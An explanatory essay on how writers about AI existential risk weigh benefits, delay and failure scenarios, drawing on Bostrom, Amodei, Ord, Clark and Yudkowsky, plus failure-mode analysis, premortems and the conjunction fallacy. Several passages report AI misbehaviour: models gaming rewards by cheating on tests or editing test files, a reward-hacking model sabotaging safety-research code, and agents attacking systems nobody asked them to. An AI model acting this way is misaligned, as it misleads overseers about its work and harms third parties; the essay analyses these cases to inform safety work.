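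Some critics think that extra effort would achieve little because researchers will probably solve the problem in the normal course of their work. Agar (2016), in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, argues that it is rational to assume people will work out how to control a superintelligence. He accepts that some existential threat remains, but does not want fear of "very improbable negative outcomes" to delay the benefits. If he is right about the odds, *p* is already so low that reducing it further would achieve little. However, people are more likely to solve the problem if some of them are worried enough to work on it, so Agar's assumption partly depends on others not sharing his attitude.

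Safety research could also fail to lower existential risk because developers respond to it by taking more chances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even larger ones. A company might refuse to release a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but be willing to release one with a 5 percent chance. If a new technique lowers the risk from 20 to 5 percent, the company releases the system, and the world faces a danger it would otherwise have avoided for the time being. The technique still helps if a less careful company would have released the system at 20 percent.

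How much a person can change *p* also depends on what she does. A general warning that AI is dangerous gives an engineer nothing to fix, which is one reason Bostrom asked for precision.

### The engineer and the meltdown

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing that few experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignored what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They called this complaint nonsense and compared it to accusing nuclear engineers who analyse meltdowns of failing to consider the benefits of cheap electricity.

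They added that the complaint did not even apply to Bostrom, because he predicted that success in controlling AI would lead to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". The phrase comes from the last sentence of his book, where Bostrom says that reaching such a future should be humanity's main moral priority. He presents it as a goal and gives no probability that people will reach it, but the phrase does show that he had the benefits in mind.

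In the survey behind Etzioni's article, Russell had answered that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, but he was still worried about it. Etzioni called anything that distant "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and counted such answers as evidence that experts saw no threat. Russell and Dafoe pointed out that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

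The analogy with nuclear engineers is a good response to the claim that studying failures means overlooking benefits. An engineer can spend her career studying meltdowns without expecting one, and still value the electricity the plant produces. Other people design the turbines and sell the power. The company pays her because preventing meltdowns makes the plant more valuable.

She has blueprints, working reactors and records of past accidents, but someone writing about superintelligence in 2016 had no design to examine, so he first had to persuade people that the failures he described could happen. In Fitch's interview, Bostrom mentioned another difference. He considered nuclear technology relatively simple to control, and thought its main danger was that someone would deliberately use it to destroy things. With superintelligence, the main worry was that it might be very hard to get the system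 to do what people planned.

Engineers could learn from Chernobyl, which Dafoe and Russell mention, but nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone. This makes the case for studying failures in advance stronger for superintelligence than for reactors.

Etzioni's point is stronger when the question is whether to build AI at all. An engineer who recommends a thicker containment wall can leave the price of electricity out of her report, but if she recommends closing the plant, she has to say what people would lose. Some people who write about AI risk want to halt AI development, and they should likewise tell readers what benefits everyone would give up. Nuclear power is an awkward example for Dafoe and Russell here, because Amodei lists it among the technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear. If he is right, talk of meltdowns has kept people from getting cheap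 electricity.

MIT Technology Review printed a short response from Etzioni, who apologised for quoting an insulting comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not address the analogy.

### What waiting costs

The case for putting risk first also assumes that disaster is permanent while the benefits can wait. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a politically unified world could postpone dangerous technologies until it had become wiser, because the natural risks of extinction are small over that time. But he added that humanity was neither unified nor wise, so he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, finds this principle hard to disagree with but notes that Bostrom gives little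 guidance on which technologies to speed up or slow down.

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considered what is lost through delay. The summary on his website describes suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" and burning up resources that an advanced civilisation could have used to support worthwhile lives. Although every year of delay wastes an enormous amount on this view, Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the earlier paper showed even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

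This is because the resources will last so long. Suppose a civilisation could use them at a steady rate for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would waste 1 percent of them, which is about as bad as adding one percentage point to *p*. So it would be worth waiting a year to lower *p* by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

This calculation takes an impersonal perspective, which gives weight to everyone who might ever live. The 2026 paper takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. They cannot wait millions of years, and about 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette.

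His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when:

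(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, they would have 60 instead of 40, and launching would increase life expectancy only if the risk was below 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure shows only the level of risk below which the average number of years people live goes up, and doesn't establish how much risk they should accept. Just below that threshold, everyone alive would almost certainly die soon, with only a small chance that they would instead live for a very long time. Most people want things besides a long life, such as for their children to grow up and for the world to carry on after they die, and a calculation of life expectancy leaves those wishes out.

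Bostrom's recommendations become more moderate when he accounts for safety improving during a delay. If the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible. If the risk is higher, it is better to wait, though typically for less than ten years. Waiting makes most sense when safety improves fairly slowly, because rapid progress soon makes the launch safe enough and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, his model implies that it is best never to launch. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

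His figures allow a rough estimate of what people lose by waiting a year. If the risk is 10 percent, launching now gives people 1,260 years of life on average (0.9 × 1,400). If people die at a constant rate and have 40 years left on average, 2.5 percent of them die each year, and those who die while waiting miss the benefits. To make up for this, a year's wait would have to lower the risk from 10 percent to about 7.8 percent.

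Assuming a constant death rate probably exaggerates the harm of a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. At that rate, the risk would have to fall by only about 0.6 percentage points to justify waiting a year. Even so, this is millions of times the reduction someone taking the impersonal perspective would require. Two people could agree that the risk is 10 percent and still disagree completely about whether to wait because they disagree about whose interests count, so it would be a mistake to call one a pessimist and the other an optimist.

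In a note at the start of the forum version of his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal perspective too but left that for later work. He stresses that anyone who wants to know the best timing overall would have to consider other important factors.

Bostrom's new paper has still dismayed some of his admirers. Olle Haggstrom, a professor of mathematical statistics, once suggested that *Superintelligence* might turn out to be the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. In *Full speed ahead*, he treats the new paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, and he writes about his chances of reaching 65 rather than dying in an AI apocalypse. A person who cares much more about the next seven years than about the next thousand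 has reason to be more cautious than the simple model suggests. In Bostrom's own calculations, giving less weight to years in the distant future makes the best launch date later, unless life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now.

Delay would postpone AI's benefits. That is a reason to be wary of slowing AI down, but not to give less attention to what could go wrong, because much safety research can go on while companies continue to develop AI. On Bostrom's figures, if launching AI immediately carried a 10 percent risk, cutting that to 9 percent would add 14 years to everyone's life expectancy, which few medical advances could match. Faster safety research can also bring the benefits forward, because people who are waiting for the risk to fall will not have to wait as long.

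Bostrom now writes more about the benefits. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with their lives in a world that technology had perfected, and the paper on timing followed two years later. This change of subject doesn't by itself show that he became more hopeful, because he had said only that studying failures was more urgent at a particular point in history. Well before *Deep Utopia*, he already thought that the risk had enough attention and that the challenge was to direct that attention constructively, as he told Fitch in the interview. One more person can make a large difference when few are working on a problem, but each additional person tends to matter less. Bostrom writes on his website that "we mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips" in the years since *Superintelligence* came out, so he doesn't think the attention led to enough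 preparation.

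## Why specific failures, and not general warnings

A warning about an AI system is more useful to its developers when it describes a failure mode, a specific way in which the system can go wrong, closely enough for people to test for it or prevent it. Suppose one person warns that a system might deceive people, and another warns that when it can't solve a programming problem, it sometimes edits the tests that check its code so that the code passes. From the second warning, developers know where to look (the test files), what to count (how often the system changes them) and what to try (locking the files).

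Testing can also show that a specific warning is wrong, but no test could settle a general claim like "AI is dangerous". If developers watch ten thousand attempts and the test files never change, they can stop worrying about that failure, at least in conditions like the ones they tested.

### A worksheet for a kettle

Engineers use a method called failure mode and effects analysis to find the ways a design could fail before it does. The US military wrote down a procedure for it in 1949, and makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices still use versions of it. A team goes through the design and asks how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next, and which existing checks would catch the problem in time.

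In the traditional version, the team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how likely the problem is to slip past the existing checks, so a high score is bad. The team multiplies the three scores and starts with the largest product. For an electric kettle, with invented scores, part of the worksheet might look like this:

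| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid latch wears loose | Boiling water spills on the user | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Switch sticks, so the kettle stays on | Kettle boils dry and may start a fire | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Indicator light burns out | User can't see that the kettle is on | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

The team starts with the latch. If it opens and closes sample lids ten thousand times before production starts, it will probably notice a weak latch, so the detection score might fall from 5 to 2 and the product from 140 to 56. For the switch, the team could add a second cut-out that trips when the heating element gets too hot. A stuck switch would then ruin the kettle without burning the house down, so severity might fall from 9 to 3 and the product from 108 to 36. The team then scores the new design and keeps revising it until it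 is satisfied.

Multiplying the scores is crude because they are only rankings. In the table, for example, a scald ranks above a house fire. In 2019, a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight.

The team can list failures without expecting them, just as an engineer can study meltdowns without expecting one. The team records how likely it thinks each failure is in the occurrence column, where a 3 means that the failure is rare. Writing about AI risk often covers how severe a failure would be but not how likely it is, so readers have to guess the likelihood.

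The method's main weakness is that people forget whatever is not on the list. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study of hospitality managers that used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The researchers removed six of the twelve causes from one branch. Managers who were aware of the missing causes should have put the probability of those causes under "all other", but they put very little of it there.

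### Imagining that the plan has failed

A team can look for what is missing from its list by holding a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. As Collins explains in *The premortem*, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, the members write down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They share these one at a time, starting with the project manager, who then goes through the full list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

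In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for people who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein blames many failures on people's reluctance to voice doubts during planning. A premortem makes doubts easier to voice because the leader tells the team to assume the plan has failed and asks them why. Anyone who answers is doing what the leader asked, so colleagues have no reason to take them for a pessimist.

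Klein supports the technique with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He reports that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent. Collins points out that people who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons than people who imagined that it might, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

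Gallop and Bischoff did assess quality in 2016. They trained 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming, then gave teams of four to six people 45 minutes to work on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Senior faculty members scored the risks each team listed. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based.

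Other results are less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies run with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. The 2,345 participants made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set a health goal, or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But it also made them more likely to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and they did no more than the other participants to improve their results.

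The studies differ in how much the participants could change. Someone predicting a basketball playoff can't affect the result, while the torpedo teams had a plan and instructions to fix it. But people setting health goals could act on them, and they too blamed outside causes. An AI company running a premortem might also fill its list with reckless competitors and slow governments, and leave out its own training methods.

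### Reward hacking, from description to remedy

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and five co-authors tried to turn general worries about AI accidents into problems that researchers could work on. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision instead of cleaning.

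Developers train many AI systems by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever scores well. The score only approximates what the developers want, so if cheating scores better than honest work, the training will reinforce cheating.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated. On one set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30 percent. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or less than 1 percent. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see exactly how they were scored. If so, developers can reduce cheating by denying the model access to the scoring code.

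Researchers at Anthropic then found that cheating could have wider effects. According to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, they told the company's model, Claude, not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Once it had cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways. His explanation is that the model had come to see itself as a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by instead asking the model to cheat whenever it could, saying that this would help them understand its training tasks.

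In Anthropic's November 2025 paper on the experiment, the model that had learned to cheat tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12 percent of the time when asked to work on it. Changing the instruction reduced the model's misaligned behaviour by 75 to 90 percent, so "solved" slightly overstates the result. The researchers had also given the model documents describing ways to cheat, which made them easier to learn, although the training tasks were ones that Anthropic really used.

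The new instruction stopped the cheating from leading to worse behaviour, but it did nothing to stop the cheating itself. By the end of training, the model still cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts. The two failures needed different remedies. Developers have to close loopholes in the tasks to prevent the cheating, and change the instruction to keep it from leading to worse behaviour. Someone who knew only that the model was misbehaving would probably have forbidden cheating more firmly, even though the trouble had started under an instruction not to cheat.

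### Why detailed stories sound likely

The detail that helps an engineer can mislead a reader about how likely a failure is. Each detail added to a story is one more thing that has to be true, so the probability of the whole story can only stay the same or fall. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People often break this rule when they judge real cases. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction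 fallacy.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The fallacy became less common, but 57 percent still committed it. A group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses saw a version with the original wording, and 36 percent of them also committed the fallacy.

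Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts, which are closer to the writing about AI. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about disasters in the following year. Half of the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2 percent. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly, and their average was 3.1 percent. Naming the earthquake made the flood seem more likely, even though it ruled out every flood with a different cause.

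Professional forecasters did no better. At a conference in Istanbul that July, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. A second group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension at 0.47 percent. Each forecaster judged only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but as a group they rated the more detailed story as more likely.

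Suppose a scenario about AI has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. A reader who finds each step likely may still conclude that the whole scenario will probably happen.

Judging by stories can also make danger seem too small. Tversky and Kahneman point out that it favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over failures that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a plan could fail in twenty independent ways, each with a probability of 3 percent. None of these stories would worry anyone much, but the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent.

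Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without imagining what would cause it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a champion college football team having a good or bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference.

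According to Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), merely specifying an outcome is enough to make people think it more likely. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, but the effect can reverse when the event is hard to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) attributes the difference to how easily people can form the image. Similarly, a person who hears that a superintelligence could kill everyone, but can't picture how, may conclude that it couldn't happen. A vivid scenario might then correct an estimate that was too low or create one that is too high, and the reader's change of mind would look the same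 in both cases.

Imagining an event repeatedly also seems to make it more plausible. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students imagine meetings with people they knew, in familiar places, that would make them feel good, bad or neither. On the day of the test, the students imagined some of these scenes once and others four times, then rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5. Imagining a scene four times instead of once raised the average rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant scenes and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones, but barely changed it for neutral ones. Unpleasant scenes were rated the least plausible when imagined once, but were level with the rest when imagined four times.

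Someone who writes about AI disasters for a living imagines them far more than four times. Szpunar and Schacter studied private encounters rather than public catastrophes, so the result may not carry over. If it does, years of describing failures could raise a writer's own estimate of the risk as well as the reader's. Emphasis on risk would then be some evidence of pessimism, even in a writer who started out hopeful and chose the subject only because it was useful.

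Looking for remedies may offset this. In a 2010 experiment that Collins describes, Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most among those who had imagined the failure. A researcher who spends half her time on fixes may therefore be less gloomy than one who only looks for ways things could go wrong.

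### Whether concern needs a story

If detail makes a story about AI going wrong sound more likely than it is, a careful writer might prefer not to tell one. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that concern about AI doesn't require such a story. He rejects the theory that training will inevitably lead AI systems to seek power, because he thinks its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He worries instead that AI systems pick up many strange behaviours for many different reasons, and that some of these will be persistent and focused, and some destructive. "We don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens", he writes, and he doesn't claim that it definitely will.

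Amodei gives examples anyway. A system might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve extermination for how they treat animals, or it might conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else. He does not need any of these to be likely. By the conjunction rule, the chance that something of this kind goes wrong is at least as high as the chance of any one example.

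But a long list of possible failures doesn't by itself show that the total risk is large. With twenty independent ways to fail, the chance of at least one failure is 46 percent if each has a 3 percent chance, but only 0.02 percent if each has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Amodei says that misalignment has a "measurable probability", but his argument doesn't show how large it is.

Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* objects to Bostrom's account of AI catastrophe because it is easy to imagine but would need a lot to go "consistently and infallibly wrong". On this view, many things must all go wrong before there is a disaster, whereas Amodei describes many possible failures, any one of which would be enough. Both descriptions can be partly right. There may be twenty ways for a system to acquire a dangerous goal, but none would lead to disaster unless the developers' monitoring also failed.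 If monitoring had a 10 percent chance of failing, the 46 percent would fall to about 5. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether one safeguard can block many kinds of failure, or whether a capable enough system would get past every safeguard.

Amodei still needs specific failures when he turns to prevention. He writes that developers can deal with any one of these traps if they know about it, but there are probably a vast number, and some may become evident only when it is too late. He therefore wants some defences that don't depend on knowing each trap in advance, such as training a model to have a good character and examining its internal workings for signs of deception. He also wants companies to publish the bad behaviour they observe, so that others can watch for it. He asks for more precision in laws, so he would start with transparency rules and leave much stronger measures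 until there is stronger evidence of danger and enough detail about it to write rules that might work.

Some readers conclude that the chance of catastrophe must be somewhere in the middle, because optimists have hopeful stories about superintelligence and pessimists have frightening ones. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can make good predictions by counting the stories on each side. Suppose someone predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. An imaginative person could fill a book with stories about how this happened, but that wouldn't make the prediction any more likely. It is too specific to come true unless something powerful is working to bring it about.

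Some people who stress the risks of AI think a good future with superintelligence is unlikely. In their view, an AI could steer the world in many directions, most of which are bad for people, and present methods give developers very little control over which one it takes. Each hopeful story describes a single narrow path, so adding more of them barely raises the estimated chance of a good outcome.

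The point about counting stories is sound, and it applies equally to frightening ones. The comparison with whales is more doubtful, because AI developers are trying to produce systems that treat people well, while nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales. The comparison therefore depends on how well developers can achieve this. Amodei thinks they can do so fairly well, partly because models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from human writing, so training does not have to build good behaviour from nothing. If he is right, the bad directions could far outnumber the good ones and still be less likely.

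If Anyone Builds It adds that a reader who weighs the stories and settles on fifty-fifty already has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. Yudkowsky and Soares still want that reader to follow the argument, because they think people who don't understand the problem are unlikely to choose a policy that solves it.

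## What writers on AI risk say they expect

Many people who write about AI disasters have also said how they think things will turn out, and those statements are better evidence of what they expect than their choice of subject. But a writer can slant a forecast to reassure customers or alarm a government, and words like "optimist" are vague, so it helps to check which event the writer was predicting and under what conditions.

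### Frightened optimists

In IAI's *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, an interview from about 2019, Nick Bostrom said that people could put him down as a "frightened optimist". He disliked having to choose between optimism and pessimism because he associated both with bias and naivety. By 2026 he was calling himself a "fretful optimist", a milder phrase. He used it in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, after Levy suggested that *Deep Utopia* was more optimistic than Bostrom's previous book and asked what had changed.

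Bostrom didn't attach a probability to either phrase, so the change of adjective doesn't show that he revised an estimate. His bleakest line in *Superintelligence*, the one about children and a bomb, was about whether people would hold back. He could doubt that they would and still think they had a fair chance of surviving what they built.

Stuart Russell, who with Dafoe compared AI safety researchers to nuclear engineers, spent much of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* on how AI could go wrong and then proposed a remedy. Developers usually give a machine a fixed objective, which Russell thinks could be disastrous if the machine is very capable and the objective leaves out something people care about. He would instead build machines that try to give people what they want while remaining unsure what that is. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting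 to would suggest it was making a mistake. He argues in a section called "Reasons for Optimism" that companies have a strong commercial incentive to get this right, since one household robot that cooked the family cat could ruin the market for all of them. He follows it with a section called "Reasons for Caution". He bases his hope on these arguments rather than on a calculated probability.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6 from any cause and 1 in 10 from AI, the highest of any risk he considered. In an interview that year, he based the AI figure on about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80 percent chance that, if they did, they would survive the transition and stay in charge of their future. Multiplying the 50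 percent by the remaining 20 percent gives the 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe.

Ord therefore thought humanity would probably get through the century, with odds of five to one in its favor. He was less sure about the whole of the future, guessing that humanity had about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and reaching something close to the best future open to it. Whether he counts as an optimist or a pessimist depends on which period is meant. His risk estimates assumed that people would start taking the risks much more seriously, and he said they would have been substantially higher otherwise. If readers became less concerned because of his 1 in 10 estimate, they would undermine one of the assumptions behind it.

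Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a speech in October 2025 titled "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) describes technology pessimists as people who think AGI is impossible, and technology optimists as people who expect that humans can build it, that it will be powerful and confusing, and that it might arrive soon. This is capability optimism, which Yudkowsky shares. Clark said he was also optimistic about people's ability to align the technology, but added that "success isn't certain" and that he was "deeply afraid".

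Clark gave two main reasons for the fear. The first was that AI systems develop more complicated goals as they get smarter, and behave strangely when those goals don't quite match what people want. He recalled a boat-racing game that he and Amodei described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The AI piloting the boat found it could score by circling through the same targets, crashing and catching fire as it went, and it never finished the race. Clark thinks developers face the same problem today when they train a language model to be helpful. His second reason was that AI systems had begun to contribute code to the tools used to train their successors. He said then that this was not yet self-improving AI. Eleven months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was starting to happen across the industry.

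Clark also suggested that people like him should spend a bit less time explaining their own views of how AI might go wrong and more time listening to what worries everyone else. This is in some tension with the case for describing failures precisely, but he was talking about how to arrive at policies the public would accept, and engineers still need precise descriptions to fix faults.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote an online book about neural networks, found it harder to be optimistic. He writes that his essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) came out of a personal crisis. He had worked on AI until 2015 and then began to doubt that he should have. He considered becoming an anti-AI activist and even taking his book offline.

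His main worry is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and inexpensive set of instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks people will probably discover one eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. The worry extends to obedient AI, because a system that did exactly what a doomsday cult asked would be as dangerous as one that escaped control.

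Nielsen has noticed that people who worry about extinction tend to find recipes for ruin plausible, while those who dismiss the worry tend not to. He suspects the difference comes from training, which gives physicists and chemists a feeling for how much power is hidden in matter and economists a feeling for scarcity. If he is right, two equally cheerful people could make very different forecasts because they studied different subjects.

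He also explains why such forecasts are hard to judge. A strong enough argument that AI will destroy humanity would probably lead people to act, which might prevent the disaster. The writer would then look like a pessimist who had been wrong. When a forecaster hopes to change the outcome, a good result doesn't show that the original odds were too gloomy.

### Amodei's odds

In September 2025, Amodei told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The phrase is broad, and Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* connected the figure with job losses and security risks as well as with disaster. Even if he meant a catastrophe, he thought other outcomes were three times as likely, though some of those would presumably be disappointing.

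Four months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he did not mean anything in the essay to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He rejected the idea that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, "or even probable". He wrote that "our odds are good" if people act with care, whereas the 25 percent was an overall figure, so the two are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he saw a 10 percent risk if people were careful and a 40 percent risk if they were not, and thought the two cases equally likely. His overall figure would be 25 percent.

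In September 2026, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. He says he changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, as it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other reason was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

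These are reasons to think the danger had grown, but part of Amodei's case for slowing down was hopeful. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models offer a great deal of insight into what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who thought alignment was hopeless would not expect the extra time to help. A person can therefore become more worried, call for a slowdown and still expect success, provided they think the delay will achieve something.

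### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to the popular idea of a doomer, but he started out as an enthusiast. As a teenager in the 1990s he wrote on the mailing list of the Extropians, whom the podcast episode *The AI Doomers* describes as libertarian techno-utopians who believed technology would redefine what it meant to be human. In a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity", he wanted superintelligence to come as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded an institute to help build it.

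He later said he had assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would work out what was right and then do it. He came to think this was a mistake. On his new view, intelligence is skill at achieving goals, and a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. A superintelligence would then be good for people only if its makers gave it goals that are good for people, and he concluded that nobody knew how to do that.

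In the title of his 2008 chapter for a volume on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, Eliezer Yudkowsky called AI "a positive and negative factor in global risk". He argued that AI could destroy humanity, but that, unlike an asteroid or a plague, it could also help, because a friendly superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. His strongest warning was against concluding too early that one understood AI, which applies to optimists and pessimists alike. TIME reported in 2023 that he had spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could, and likely would, kill all of humanity. The length of time is about right, but his forecast was less constant than that description suggests.

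By 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky had largely given up hope. In his post "Death with Dignity", he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and that since survival was "unattainable", people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He published it on April Fools' Day and teased readers about whether he meant it, but few who knew his other writing took it for a joke.

He defined dignity mathematically, using the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Anything that doubles those odds earns one bit of dignity, wherever they start:

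| | Odds before | Odds after | Dignity gained | Rise in chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-hopeless case | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 1 bit | 0.1 points |
| Even chance | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 bit | 16.7 points |

In the simple model of leverage, the second improvement is worth more than 160 times as much as the first, but Yudkowsky's scale treats them as equal. The scale gives people who expect to fail a reason to keep working carefully. Yudkowsky stressed the risk and expected failure himself, so he is a partial exception to the rule that people who work to prevent a disaster think they can prevent it.

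*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, is just as grim about the consequences of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, but more hopeful that people can avoid building it. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity could halt development, and that with a lot more time it could even put itself in a good position to build superintelligence safely. They think the future is likely to be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out.

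They also say that they are much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and drug development, and somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst scenarios for climate change. They mean that they have higher hopes for those technologies, not that they are cheerful people, and they call themselves realists by disposition. That description is flattering, but their views on these other subjects are hard to reconcile with the theory that they fear AI because they fear everything.

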